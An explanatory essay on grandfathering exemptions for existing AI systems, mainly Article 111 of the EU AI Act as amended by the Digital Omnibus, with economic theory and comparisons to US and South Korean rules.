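# Grandfathering in AI regulation: how existing projects and new ones are treated differently

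## What grandfathering is and why lawmakers allow it

Grandfathering means exempting what already exists from a new rule, whether permanently, temporarily or on conditions. If a town decides that houses must stand at least 50 feet from the road, an existing house 30 feet away can normally stay where it is. Legislators have made similar exemptions for power plants, pesticides, firearms and professional licences, and they now make them for artificial intelligence. The cut-off date separates exempt systems from those the new rule covers, and a system in use or on sale before that date is called a legacy system. Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, notes that lawyers use the word "grandfathering" widely but it seldom appears in statutes.

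The word "grandfathering" comes from the voting laws of the American South. Between 1890 and 1908, several Southern states, including Louisiana and North Carolina, introduced literacy tests, poll taxes and property requirements to keep Black citizens from voting. These rules would also have excluded many poor white men, so some states exempted anyone whose ancestors had held the right to vote before the Civil War. The exemption did not mention race, but hardly any Black citizen had an ancestor who could vote before the war. Oklahoma adopted a similar clause in 1910, which the Supreme Court struck down in *Guinn v. United States* (1915). The term has since lost its racial meaning, and some lawyers now prefer "legacy clause", but lawmakers who choose a cut-off date still decide who benefits from the exemption.

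### Kinds of exemption

The owner of the house near the road is permanently exempt from having to move it. Shavell finds this sensible because moving a house costs tens of thousands of dollars and the neighbours' gain is mostly aesthetic. Zoning law gives existing owners less protection where health and safety are at stake. American courts have required owners of old septic tanks to pay to connect to new sewers, and the operator of an existing sand pit to comply with a new fencing ordinance.

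Other exemptions end on a set date, called a sunset date. Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, observes that a five-year delay gives an owner partial relief, and that the amount depends on how much life the investment has left. Five years is a short reprieve for a coal plant that would run for fifty, but it is in effect a full exemption for a software product that its maker would have replaced within that time anyway.

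Lawmakers can also make an exemption depend on the exempted project staying largely unchanged. The US Clean Air Act exempts power plants built before 1970 from the standards for later plants, but a plant may lose its exemption if its owner makes a major modification that significantly raises emissions. Routine maintenance does not count, and plant owners and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) have gone to court over what "routine" means. Zoning ordinances often use a cruder test, ending the exemption if a renovation costs more than, say, half the building's value. The European Union's AI Act also limits how much existing high-risk systems can change before they lose their exemption.

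An old product may also be exempt without any legislator having written an exemption, because a rule covers it on paper but no official ever applies the rule. *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* (Huber, 1983) describes how this can happen when an agency has to act first. The owner of an old hazard pays nothing until the agency acts, and with a good lawyer that "may mean forever". An informal exemption has no cut-off date or sunset date, and modifying the product does not end it, because nobody is checking for modifications.

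### Reasons for granting one

The reason for grandfathering that economists have analyzed most carefully is the cost of retrofitting, which means altering an existing system to meet a newer rule. Shavell's example is a factory that installed a smoke scrubber five years ago, in compliance with the rules at the time. A better and cheaper scrubber is now available, and a new factory should install it. The old factory would have to buy the new scrubber, remove the old one and perhaps rebuild around it. The public would benefit only from the extra smoke the new scrubber catches, since the old one already catches some.

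The comparison fits in one line. Let *h* be the harm from an accident, *p*₁ its probability with the old device, *p*₂ its probability with the new one, and *c* the cost of changing over. Keeping the old device is better for society as long as

*p*₁*h* < *c* + *p*₂*h*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the harm *h* is $500,000, that the old device leaves a 2 percent risk, and that the new one costs $6,000 and leaves a 1 percent risk. Keeping the old device costs $10,000 in expected harm. Replacing it costs $11,000, which is $6,000 for the new device plus $5,000 in expected harm, so the old device should stay. A new factory with no device and a 10 percent risk faces $50,000 in expected harm, so it should buy the new device and reduce its total cost to $11,000.

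Shavell limits the argument to precautions that last. Inspecting a tank for leaks costs the same this year whether or not the owner inspected it last year, so a stricter inspection rule should apply to everyone at once. In AI, retraining a model on better data, or redesigning a product so that a person can overrule it, resembles replacing a scrubber. Watching for failures and reporting incidents are much more like inspecting a tank, so a system's age is a poor reason to skip them. The factory in the scrubber example had also obeyed an earlier rule, whereas many AI systems went on sale when there was no such rule to obey. Shavell thinks the argument can extend to previously unregulated activities, but the protection already in place is then whatever the developer chose to build, which may be very little.

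The more familiar reason is fairness to people who built a house, trained for a profession or bought a machine under the old rule. A new rule that makes their investment worthless seems to change the terms after the deal. Grandfathering also keeps services running. If every power plant or hospital computer system had to stop until it met a new standard, the public would go without electricity or care.

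Regulators also have limited staff. An office that can review a year's new products cannot, in the same year, also review everything already on sale. This is a reason to review old products later, but it does not by itself justify exempting them permanently. Exemptions do save some work compared with compensating owners. As Kaplow notes, officials must assess each owner's loss to pay compensation, but only have to decide who qualifies for an exemption.

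Finally, exempting incumbents helps to get laws passed. An incumbent is a product or organisation already established in a field, and a new entrant is one seeking to enter it. Incumbent organisations can lobby against a bill, while many of the entrants that will bear its cost do not exist yet. Kaplow gives the example of taxi owners who paid high prices for their licences and will fight deregulation unless someone compensates them. He is wary of offering such relief because it goes to the losers with political influence, whether the reform is good or bad, and because an interest group that expects protection later has more reason to lobby for special treatment in the first place. An exemption can even leave incumbents better off than before the law, because a ban that binds only new manufacturers protects existing ones from competition. Shavell, who defends grandfathering in principle, concedes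 that its appeal to incumbents may explain why there is "perhaps too much" of it.

### The case against relief, and the reply from reliance

Most legal scholars once accepted that a change in the law should, at least in some cases, spare people who had relied on the old one. Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, argued that such government relief is usually a mistake, because uncertainty about what the government will do is much like other uncertainty, which people normally deal with through markets. Adler, in *Legal Transitions*, credits the article with overturning that view.

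Kaplow's later restatement uses floods to explain the reasoning. A person who bears her own losses will build less on land that is likely to flood. If the government promises to pay half of any damage, she ignores that half when she decides how much to build, and she builds too much. Private insurance need not have this effect, because an insurer can charge more for a bigger building on a riskier site. The same reasoning applies to a firm considering a product that the government will ban if it turns out to be harmful. Without relief, the firm invests less the more likely the harm is, which is what the public should want. If the firm expects an exemption, it invests as if the ban would not apply to it.

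In this analysis, grandfathering is worse than compensation. Both distort a firm's earlier choices in the same way, but with compensation the product at least disappears once the ban takes effect, whereas an exemption lets existing producers continue. If legislators announce a cut-off date in advance, firms may also rush to qualify before it. An AI developer who expects a rule on documenting training data has a reason to keep good records now, since reconstructing them later is expensive. If she expects anything released before the cut-off date to be exempt, she has less reason to keep records and more reason to release early.

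Kaplow states openly that his argument assumes the new rule is a good one, since relief from a bad rule does good, and that people can foresee how the government will treat existing investments. In 2003 he said he was offering a framework, not a blanket recommendation, and blamed some readings of the 1986 article on his own "excessive exuberance or carelessness".

Shavell makes a more basic objection. He argues that Kaplow's criticism holds mainly under strict liability, where a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, and decides for itself how careful to be. If the law dictates which scrubber a factory must install, the owner has no choice that the prospect of an exemption could distort. Shavell grants that exemptions can still affect whatever the rules leave open. This concession matters a great deal for AI, because before a cut-off date developers decide most of the relevant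 matters, such as what to test, what to record and when to release, under few binding standards. Kaplow's worry therefore applies better to them than to the owner of a regulated factory.

Some argue that people who relied on the old law deserve relief when it changes. Kaplow calls this argument circular, because people can reasonably expect relief only if the government usually gives it, so their expectations cannot settle whether it should. Hasen (2010), in *Legal Transitions and the Problem of Reliance*, accepts the logic but denies that it defeats the older view. Defenders of that view rarely claimed that reliance was enough on its own, and nobody seriously proposes to exempt existing investors every time Congress raises a tax rate. The defenders' narrower claim concerned laws meant to encourage people to act. A tax break for drilling oil wells, for example, works like a conditional promise.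 A government that withdraws it after the drilling has begun owes something to those who took up the offer, unless the conditions that would justify withdrawing it have come about.

Fisch, another legal scholar, focuses instead on how settled the law was. In Fisch's view, people rely most on rules that have long been stable, so retroactive changes to those rules deserve the most suspicion. Kaplow doubts that anyone could reliably identify settled areas of law, since a reform that once looked very unlikely looks increasingly likely as it approaches.

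On either test, a company that sold an AI system simply because no law prohibited it has a weak claim. Nobody invited it to rely on the absence of a law, and the law was far from settled. A company that got a regulator's approval for its product has a stronger claim, although how much stronger depends on what the regulator promised in the approval.

### Old risks and new risks

Retrofit costs and reliance explain why a legislator might spare old products from a particular rule. Huber noticed that American law also used different procedures for old and new risks. New products usually face screening, in which a company needs a licence before it can sell the product. Old products face standard-setting, in which the company carries on until an agency tells it to do something differently. In 1983 the EPA screened new chemicals and new pesticides, but it mostly just set standards for old chemicals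 and left most old pesticides alone.

The choice of procedure determines whether the regulator or the company bears the burden of proof. The Food and Drug Administration can refuse to license a new food additive without showing that it is dangerous, as long as the manufacturer has failed to show that it is safe. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets workplace standards, tried to place a similar burden on employers over cancer-causing chemicals, but in the 1980 benzene case the Supreme Court ruled that OSHA itself had to demonstrate a significant risk. When little is known about a product, this difference keeps it off the market if it is new but lets it remain if it is already being sold.

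The applicant pays for the evidence under screening, while the agency pays under standard-setting. Huber points out that if the tests for a pesticide cost $20 million and the manufacturer expects to earn $19 million from it, the manufacturer will never submit it, however safe it is. Delay hurts the applicant for a licence, who earns nothing while the patent runs down, but it benefits the owner of an old product, who puts off the cost of complying. Statutes on old risks also tend to limit what an agency may demand. OSHA's rules had to be "feasible", and in 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a cotton-dust standard that OSHA estimated would still leave 15 percent of textile workers with byssinosis, a lung disease. A stricter standard would have cost the industry too much.

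Huber attributes the double standard to politics. Owners and customers of an old product know what they stand to lose and complain, while people who would have benefited from a product that never reached the market do not know they have lost anything. He thought the result perverse because new products mostly replace old ones and are, he wrote, "almost uniformly safer". He supports this with examples but no systematic data, and the premise is shaky for AI, where a new system may well replace an older one but may also do things that no earlier product could. His account of the procedures remains valid without this premise. Congress has since rewritten some of the statutes he described, but the questions of who must prove safety and who bears the burden of delay apply to any regime that reviews new AI systems before sale and leaves old ones to later enforcement.

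### AI-adjacent projects and some terms of EU law

All this assumes that officials can tell which products a rule covers. An AI-adjacent project contains AI, supplies data to it or could host it, but is known as something else. A simulation game could host AI agents. Developers can train models on the pages a web archive stores. A hospital scoring tool may contain a predictive model, although staff know it as part of the patient record system. The people who run such projects may not realise that a new AI law concerns them, and a regulator looking for AI companies may not find them. The projects can therefore end up informally exempt, whether or not the written law exempts them.

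Under the EU's AI Act, the company that develops the hospital tool and supplies it under its own name is the provider, and the hospital that uses it is the deployer. The provider places the tool on the market when it first makes it available in the Union. If the tool serves one of the sensitive uses that the Act lists, or belongs to a regulated product such as certain medical devices, it can be a high-risk AI system, subject to the Act's main safety duties. The provider of a new high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows that the system meets the requirements. This is a form of pre-market review, a check that a product must pass before anyone may sell or use it. A substantial modification is a change large enough that the law treats an existing system as new. A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and developers build such models into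 many different systems, so a tool that a hospital bought years ago may now contain a much newer model.

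## Which existing AI systems the new laws exempt, and for how long

Article 111 of the EU's AI Act governs AI that companies and public bodies were already selling or using when the Act's duties began. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties start in stages, so Article 111 has several cut-off dates. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved some of these dates when it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for hiring tools, exam-marking software and other listed sensitive uses were due to begin. It postponed those duties and their cut-off date by 16 months, giving providers that much longer to put a system on sale and have it exempt.

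The Future of Life Institute's *Article 111* shows the old and new wording together. Each of the article's four paragraphs covers a different kind of AI. The exemption ends on a set date for every kind except high-risk systems meant for private customers, which can stay exempt as long as their design stays the same.

### Border and police databases

Paragraph 1 covers AI components of the EU's large databases on borders, asylum and policing. These include the Schengen Information System, in which police and border guards look up wanted people and stolen documents, and Eurodac, which stores asylum seekers' fingerprints. If an authority put such a component into service before 2 August 2027, it has until 31 December 2030 to make the component comply with the Act. In the meantime, officials must take the Act into account in the evaluations that each database's own law requires, and legislators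 must do so when they amend or replace that law.

The Omnibus moved the start of the first high-risk duties to December 2027 but kept paragraph 1's cut-off of 2 August 2027. On a plain reading, a component that an authority installs in autumn 2027 is too late for paragraph 1, so it falls under the rule for public authorities in paragraph 2 and must comply by 2 August 2030. It would then have to comply almost five months earlier than one installed before the cut-off. There is no obvious reason for this, and it may be an oversight.

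### High-risk systems in private use

Paragraph 2 covers all other high-risk systems. If a system was on the market or in service before the cut-off date, the Act applies to its operators only if they significantly change its design after that date. "Operators" include providers, deployers, importers and distributors.

The original paragraph 2 had a single cut-off, 2 August 2026. The new wording refers to the date on which the Act's chapter on high-risk systems applies, which now depends on the type of system. The date is 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, school admissions and remote biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, lifts and toys. The wording is slightly imprecise, because parts of the same chapter have applied since August 2025, but those parts concern only the bodies that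 check products.

The Digital Omnibus delayed the AI Act's duties for regulated products by one year and extended the cut-off for exemption by two. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the duties were originally due to begin in August 2027, but only systems on the market before August 2026 were exempt. A diagnostic device first sold in early 2027 would have had no exemption when the duties began a few months later. Now the duties begin in August 2028, and everything first sold before then is exempt.

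The AI Act largely exempts AI in cars, aircraft and, since the Omnibus, machinery, leaving it to the safety laws for those sectors. The European Commission must add matching AI requirements to the machinery law by August 2028.

For systems in private use, the exemption in paragraph 2 has no end date. It lasts until somebody significantly changes the design, so the legislators' term for it, "grace period", is misleading. *Recital 177* of the original Act treats a significant change as equivalent to a substantial modification, and providers and regulators may well disagree about which updates count.

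Read literally, paragraph 2 exempts these systems from everything in the Act except the prohibitions, so their providers would not have to rebuild them, monitor them or report serious incidents. Shavell's argument about retrofit costs could justify not requiring providers to rebuild old systems, but it doesn't justify exempting them from monitoring or reporting.

### Systems for public authorities

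Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if nobody has changed the systems' design. In Recital 177 the legislators justify this exception by "public accountability". People often have no alternative to a public service. For example, an applicant for housing benefit cannot apply to another state because she distrusts the software.

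The Omnibus kept this deadline but postponed the duties for new systems, which shortened the period in which old and new public systems follow different rules. That period fell from four years under the original Act to two years and eight months for the listed sensitive uses, and from three years to two for regulated products. The public gains nothing from the shorter gap, because old systems have the same deadline as before and new ones have to comply later.

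It may be hard to tell which systems this deadline covers. A program that scores welfare claims for fraud is clearly meant for public authorities. A hospital scoring tool is less clear, because the provider may sell it to both public hospitals and private clinics. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider writes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. If those documents mention hospitals in general, the public hospital's copy probably has to comply by 2030, but it is unclear whether the private clinic's identical copy does. A provider that has made the tool comply for public hospitals might as well supply that version to all its customers, though the Act does not clearly require it to.

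### General-purpose models and generated content

Paragraph 3 covers general-purpose AI models. Their providers' duties, which include documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training content, began on 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then must comply by 2 August 2027, even if they leave the model unchanged. They could presumably withdraw the model before the deadline instead, which may be cheaper if it is ageing.

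Oddly, under this rule the provider of an old model must have the required documentation from August 2027, but the provider of a high-risk product built on that model, such as a private hiring or medical tool, may have no obligations under the Act.

Paragraph 4 is new and has the shortest deadline. Since 2 August 2026, providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video have had to mark the output so that software can detect that it is artificial. Providers of systems on the market before that date have until 2 December 2026 to comply. Legislators said this was to let providers adapt "without disrupting the market". A provider that launched an image generator in July 2026 can therefore leave its pictures unmarked until December, but a provider that launched one in September must mark them immediately. According to the law firm Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the Act's other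 transparency duties apply from August as planned, and the Commission has published guidelines to help companies meet them.

The duty with the four-month exemption may take much less work to meet than the one with the open-ended exemption in paragraph 2. A company that runs an image generator on its own servers can add a marking step for all its users at once. Finding out where the training data for a five-year-old hiring tool came from could be far harder, and perhaps impossible if nobody kept records.

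### Prohibitions apply regardless of age

The bans in Article 5 of the Act apply to a system regardless of when it was sold, because the exemptions in paragraphs 1 and 2 of Article 111 expressly do not affect Article 5. Most of the bans have applied since 2 February 2025. They cover, among other things, certain kinds of social scoring and, except for medical and safety purposes, AI that infers employees' emotions at work.

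The Omnibus added two bans that apply from 2 December 2026, one on AI that makes sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and one on AI that makes child sexual abuse material. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider may not place a system on the market if its purpose is to make such material, or if it foreseeably produces such material and lacks adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system for that purpose, however old the system is. The ban therefore covers someone who uses a 2023 image generator to make a nude image of a colleague without their consent, but not someone who uses it to draw landscapes, even if its safeguards are poor.

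Legislators can evidently bind existing systems quickly when they think the harm is serious enough. These systems had about four months to comply after the Omnibus took effect.

### How one sale can cover many more

Article 111 exempts systems that were on the market before the cut-off date, but it does not define what counts as the same system. If a company sold a hundred copies of a program before that date and sells another hundred afterwards, the later copies are also exempt, according to recital 39 of the Omnibus.

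Recital 39, one of the numbered paragraphs in which EU legislators give their reasons for the law, bases the exemption on when the first unit of a "type and model" went on the market or into service in the Union. If the provider lawfully supplied at least one unit before the cut-off, it can go on supplying other units of the same type and model without "additional obligations, requirements or the need for additional certification", as long as the design stays unchanged. After a significant change, the provider must comply in full, which includes a conformity assessment.

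If a company licenses a CV-screening program to one employer on 15 November 2027 and the same program to 500 more in March 2029, then on the reasoning in recital 39, all 500 later copies are exempt because of the first one. The recital sets no minimum number of early sales and no date after which new sales stop being exempt.

This is more generous than the zoning exemption for the house near the road, which would not let a builder put up 500 identical houses beside it. It also differs from EU product law, which usually applies to each item individually. A toy maker's new batch normally has to meet the rules in force when it goes on sale, even if the design is ten years old.

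The term "type and model" comes from physical goods and works differently for software. A manufacturer of hospital scanners pays to build each one and will retool its factory at some point. A software company can supply another copy at almost no cost. The legislators also did not explain what a "unit" of software is. It could be a licence, an installation or a customer's account. If the company runs one program on its own servers for everybody, there may be only one unit, already in service, which new customers log in to. On any of these readings, the number of people affected can grow long after the cut-off date. However, the condition that the design stay unchanged matters more for software than for scanners, because software companies update their products often.

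Courts may not accept all of this. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide, a recital is not binding by itself, although it influences how courts and regulators interpret the articles. Article 111 does not mention types, models or units, so a court could decide that a licence sold in 2029 does not count as a system "placed on the market" in 2027. But recital 39 addresses the question so directly that a provider has good reason to rely on it.

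### Two hiring tools, two months apart

Suppose two companies make CV-screening tools with the same design, training data and error rate. One first sells its tool in November 2027 and the other in January 2028. Both sell only to private employers, and neither changes the design afterwards. Hiring is one of the listed sensitive uses, so the cut-off is 2 December 2027, which falls between the two sale dates.

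The table compares the main duties, using Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act.

| Matter | Tool first sold in November 2027 | Tool first sold in January 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | No duty | The provider must run a risk management process and consider effects on vulnerable groups |
| Training data | No duty | The provider must use relevant and sufficiently representative data, look for discriminatory bias and take steps against it |
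| Technical documentation | No duty | The provider must write it before the first sale and keep it available to authorities for ten years |
| Event logs | No duty | The tool must record events automatically, and the provider and employer must keep the logs they control for at least six months |
| Instructions | No duty | The provider must give the tool's accuracy, its limitations and its known risks |
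| Human oversight | No duty | The provider must design the tool so that a person can overrule or stop it, and the employer must assign competent people to do so |
| Conformity assessment | No duty | The provider must complete it before the first sale, then add the CE marking and register the tool |
| Problems after sale | No duty | The provider must monitor the tool and correct faults, and the employer must report serious incidents and suspend use if the tool presents a risk |
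| Informing people | No duty | The employer must tell job applicants that it uses the tool, and must tell affected workers and their representatives before using it at work |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Generally no duty for a private employer | Generally no duty for a private employer |
| Prohibited practices | The bans apply | The bans apply |
| Data protection law | It applies | It applies |

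An applicant whom the January tool rejects in 2029 should at least know that the employer used AI. If the rejection seems discriminatory, an authority can ask the provider for its documentation and logs. The AI Act gives no such help to an applicant rejected by the November tool, even if the employer bought the licence in 2029. She still has rights under data protection and discrimination law, and her country may have stricter rules on AI at work, which the Act allows. Those rights may be harder to use if nobody recorded how the tool reached its decision.

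The November tool may be just as good as the January one. The example assumes that they are equally accurate on the day they go on sale, and the November provider may do everything in the right-hand column voluntarily, perhaps because large customers insist. The January provider carries out its own conformity assessment, and a careless company could do this badly. Among the listed sensitive uses, only biometric ones can need an outside assessor. The practical difference is that authorities can demand to see the January provider's work and penalise it for falling short.

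If the November provider significantly changes its tool in 2028, all the duties in the table apply to it. The January provider has already done most of the work those duties require, so it can improve its product more easily.

If the November provider had designed its tool for city governments, it and its customers would have to comply by August 2030. If it had already been selling the tool in the example in 2025, nothing would change from the example, because the exemption does not depend on how long before the cut-off a system went on sale.

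### The dispute over the delay

The exemption became controversial in spring 2026, when the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had each backed a postponement but had not agreed on a final text. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), an article in Tech Policy Press, cites several critics who complain that because the Act already exempted existing systems, every month of delay added another month's worth of new products to the exempt group.

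Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, called the provision "a loophole" and "a weak spot". He was particularly worried that companies would hurry to release the riskiest systems, because these have the most obligations and their makers save the most by selling before the deadline. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, gave the example of hiring software, saying that a system that reaches the market before 2 December 2027 "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely" unless somebody substantially alters it. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, also expected a race to market and predicted that "a large part" of the high-risk systems on sale before that date would never have to comply.

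The final text kept the dates these critics objected to, so their reading of the law remains sound. Soares gives the deadline for public authorities as 31 December 2030, which is the date for the border and police databases. The correct deadline is August 2030, but the difference barely affects the argument.

Companies have the incentive to race that Kaplow described for any cut-off date legislators announce in advance, and the table of duties gives an idea of what a provider could save. A company whose hiring tool is nearly finished in autumn 2027 would have an obvious reason to find one customer before December, especially since recital 39 lets that sale cover later ones. But the critics were predicting what companies would do, and Vranken gave no figure for his "large part". His forecast also depends on how often providers will change their designs. Software companies rarely go years without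 changing a product, so many of these systems may lose their exemption sooner than he suggests.

Exempt providers do not have to register in the EU's database of high-risk systems, so the authorities will have no complete list of the systems that entered the market in time to qualify. This will make it difficult to check whether a provider was right to claim the exemption.

Defenders of the postponement could point to delays in the technical standards, which are supposed to turn the Act's general requirements into tests that a provider can run. For example, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate level of accuracy", and a hiring company cannot easily tell what that means in numbers. In the recitals to the Omnibus, the legislators noted these delays and said that member states had been slow to set up the national authorities that would supervise the rules. They concluded that keeping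 the August 2026 date risked raising costs significantly. The European Commission also cited problems that companies and others had raised in its consultations during 2025.

The Commission had first proposed tying the start of the duties to the readiness of this supporting material. The law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the final text uses fixed dates instead. These let companies plan, and they prevent further delay each time a standards committee falls behind. They also mean that a company that wants the exemption can know exactly when it must make its first sale. A floating date would have made that sale harder to time, but it would also have left everyone else unsure when to comply.

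The lack of standards is a good reason to delay the duties, but a much weaker reason to indefinitely exempt systems that go on sale in the meantime. Once the standards exist, the provider of the November tool can apply them just as the provider of the January tool can. The legislators could have postponed the duties and still set a date by which every earlier system had to comply.

Recital 177 gives three reasons for the exemption: legal certainty, time for operators to adapt, and continuity for those already using AI systems. These are serious concerns, since an employer that bought a lawful tool in 2025 should not have to switch it off overnight because the rules changed. But a deadline several years away would meet most of them, and the article that contains the exemption already sets such deadlines for public authorities, border databases and general-purpose models. A fixed date would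 also give at least as much certainty as an exemption that depends on what counts as a significant change.

Recital 177 does not spell out the best argument for a permanent exemption, which is that some old systems might cost so much to bring into compliance that their providers would withdraw them, and a few of those systems might be useful and safe. Shavell's comparison of costs and risks could then favour leaving those few alone. That would justify exempting particular systems after somebody had examined them. It is harder to justify exempting every private system unexamined, and harder still to exempt copies that nobody has bought yet, because a customer who signs up in 2029 can see the new law before she pays and so has not relied on the old one.

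Critics also suspect that lobbying shaped the Omnibus. Soares cites an analysis by Corporate Europe Observatory and another campaign group, LobbyControl, which found that 69 percent of Commission meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16 percent with non-governmental organisations. Vranken described one consultation where all but one of the 11 or 12 participants came from industry. This fits Kaplow's warning that exemptions tend to go to those with political influence, but it does not show that lobbying produced this exemption. Legislators had already written it into the Act in 2024, and businesses would naturally attend meetings about rules that apply to them.

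In April, Caroli objected that the Council wanted the new ban on sexual deepfakes to start only around February 2027. The final text brought the start forward to December 2026.

### The United States and South Korea

American and South Korean rules mostly attach duties to an organisation or to its use of AI, and less often to the day a product first went on sale. As a result, they need fewer special clauses for existing systems. Five of them make a useful comparison:

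- California's SB 53, from 2025, covers developers of the largest "frontier" models.
- New York's RAISE Act covers much the same developers.
- Colorado's 2024 AI law covers automated decisions in areas such as hiring and lending.
- The US government's memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025, covers federal agencies.
- South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, covers AI businesses in general.

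Legislators in New York and Colorado have changed their AI laws since first passing them, so anyone who depends on a particular duty should check the current wording.

| Rule | Treatment of existing systems |
|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Partial exemption. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one, so an unchanged older model needs no report. Duties to report critical safety incidents apply whatever the model's age. |
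| New York, RAISE Act | Apparently the same partial exemption, since the amended act follows California's closely. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. |
| Colorado, AI law as passed in 2024 | No exemption. Organisations had to assess high-risk systems they were using, old or new, at least once a year. Legislators later postponed the law, and these duties may no longer be the current ones. |
| US federal agencies, M-25-21 | No exemption. Agencies had one year to apply minimum safeguards to high-impact AI, including systems already in use, and must stop using any that fall short unless a senior official grants a waiver. |
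| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Apparently no general exemption. The government promised to hold off on fines for at least the first year, which helps old and new systems alike. |

California's approach follows Shavell's distinction more closely than the EU's does. A developer in California does not have to write a release report for a model it released years ago, but it must report any future dangerous failure in that model. In the EU, Article 111(2) frees the provider of an exempt hiring tool from both kinds of duty.

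The federal memorandum, M-25-21, is the strictest of the five towards old systems. Like the EU's rule for public authorities, it sets a deadline, but that deadline was April 2026 rather than August 2030. But the memorandum binds only federal agencies, and a later administration can replace it without Congress's approval. M-25-21 replaced a memorandum that the previous administration had issued a year earlier.

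## When an updated system counts as a new one

A high-risk system in private use stays exempt from most of the EU's AI Act until its design changes significantly, so the length of the exemption depends on which updates count as significant. The Act has one test for high-risk systems, and the European Commission has published a different one for general-purpose models. The same update can meet one test but not the other.

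### The test for high-risk systems

Article 3(23) of the Act defines a substantial modification. For a system that is already on sale or in use, the definition comes down to these questions:

1. Did the provider foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment? If so, it is not a substantial modification.
2. If not, does the change affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on accuracy, training data and human oversight? If so, it is substantial.
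3. Does the change alter the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system? If so, it is also substantial.

A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment. An employer that substantially modifies a hiring tool it bought becomes the provider of the modified tool and takes on all of a provider's duties.

*Recital 128*, which explains the rule, is stricter. It treats a system as new whenever a change "may affect" compliance, such as a change of operating system or software architecture. Under the article, a provider that moves its program to a new operating system could test it, find that it works as before and carry on. Under the recital, the move might be enough to make the program new. Only the article is binding, so the provider has the better argument, but it would be wise to keep the test results.

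The idea of substantial modification comes from EU product law. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) adds some detail from the Commission's "Blue Guide", a non-binding handbook on product rules. Under the Blue Guide, a product becomes new when a change alters its performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee, and creates a new kind of hazard or raises the level of risk. Software updates and repairs can count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. A provider that has to repeat its assessment does not need to retest anything the change did not affect. The paper is part of a series by the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series, but the views in the paper are Schnurr's own.

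The Blue Guide's test is whether a change increases risk, whereas the Act's is whether it affects compliance, for better or worse. An update that makes a hiring tool fairer would not count as substantial under the Blue Guide, but it might under a literal reading of the Act. Discouraging such updates would be perverse, so regulators may well follow the Blue Guide on this point.

### Changes planned in advance

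Some AI systems keep learning after their provider sells them. A hiring tool might adjust its rankings every night based on which applicants recruiters chose to interview. If each adjustment made the tool a new system, the provider would need a new conformity assessment every day.

Article 43(4) deals with this by exempting changes that the provider determined in advance, assessed in the initial conformity assessment and recorded in the technical documentation. For example, the provider of the hiring tool could state that the tool will adjust itself nightly, that its accuracy will stay above a set level, and that the gap between the shares of men and women it shortlists will stay below a set limit. As Schnurr points out, the exception covers the tool only while it stays within limits like these.

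Article 43(4) covers only systems that continue to learn, but the definition in Article 3(23) excludes any change that the provider planned in the initial assessment. A provider whose engineers retrain a tool twice a year can therefore include the retraining in that assessment. Schnurr notes that this lets providers choose strategically how broad to make the first assessment. A broad one takes more work at the start but lets the provider make more changes without a new assessment.

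The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a similar approach for medical software, called a predetermined change control plan. According to Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, the plan has two parts. The pre-specifications describe the kinds of change the manufacturer expects to make, and the algorithm change protocol sets out how it will make them while keeping the device safe and effective. The manufacturer must also monitor the device's performance in real use and maintain quality controls. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without seeking approval for each one.

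The main difference is who checks the plan. The FDA can refuse a plan that is too vague or too broad. In the EU, the provider of a hiring tool does its own conformity assessment, so it can write a generous plan, and an authority may not read it until something goes wrong. The rules for EU medical devices that need an outside assessor are closer to the American model.

Neither approach works well for changes that nobody can describe in advance. A manufacturer can reasonably predict the effect of recalibrating a scan reader on more scans of the same kind, but a company that plans to install next year's language model in its product cannot say much about how that model will behave. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, considers it "practically untenable" to anticipate every permissible change, especially for generative AI.

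A planned change to one system can also make another work less well. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and an alarm system on the ward uses that estimate to decide how closely to watch the patient afterwards. The provider of the risk system recalibrates it on newer patients under a plan it declared in advance, and its estimates for elderly patients improve. But the provider of the alarm system tested it with the old estimates, so it may now work less well even though nobody has changed it. Neither system has undergone a substantial modification, so neither provider has to repeat its assessment.

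### Exempt systems have no first assessment

The definition of substantial modification relies on comparing a changed system with its initial conformity assessment. A hiring tool that is exempt because its provider sold it before the cut-off date never had such an assessment, so the definition is hard to apply to the systems whose exemption depends on it.

Recital 177 equates the "significant change" that ends the exemption with a substantial modification. The recital, as the European Commission publishes it, refers to changes in "design or intended purpose", but Article 111(2) mentions only design. A provider could therefore argue that putting an unchanged system to a new use does not end the exemption, and a regulator could cite the recital to argue that it does.

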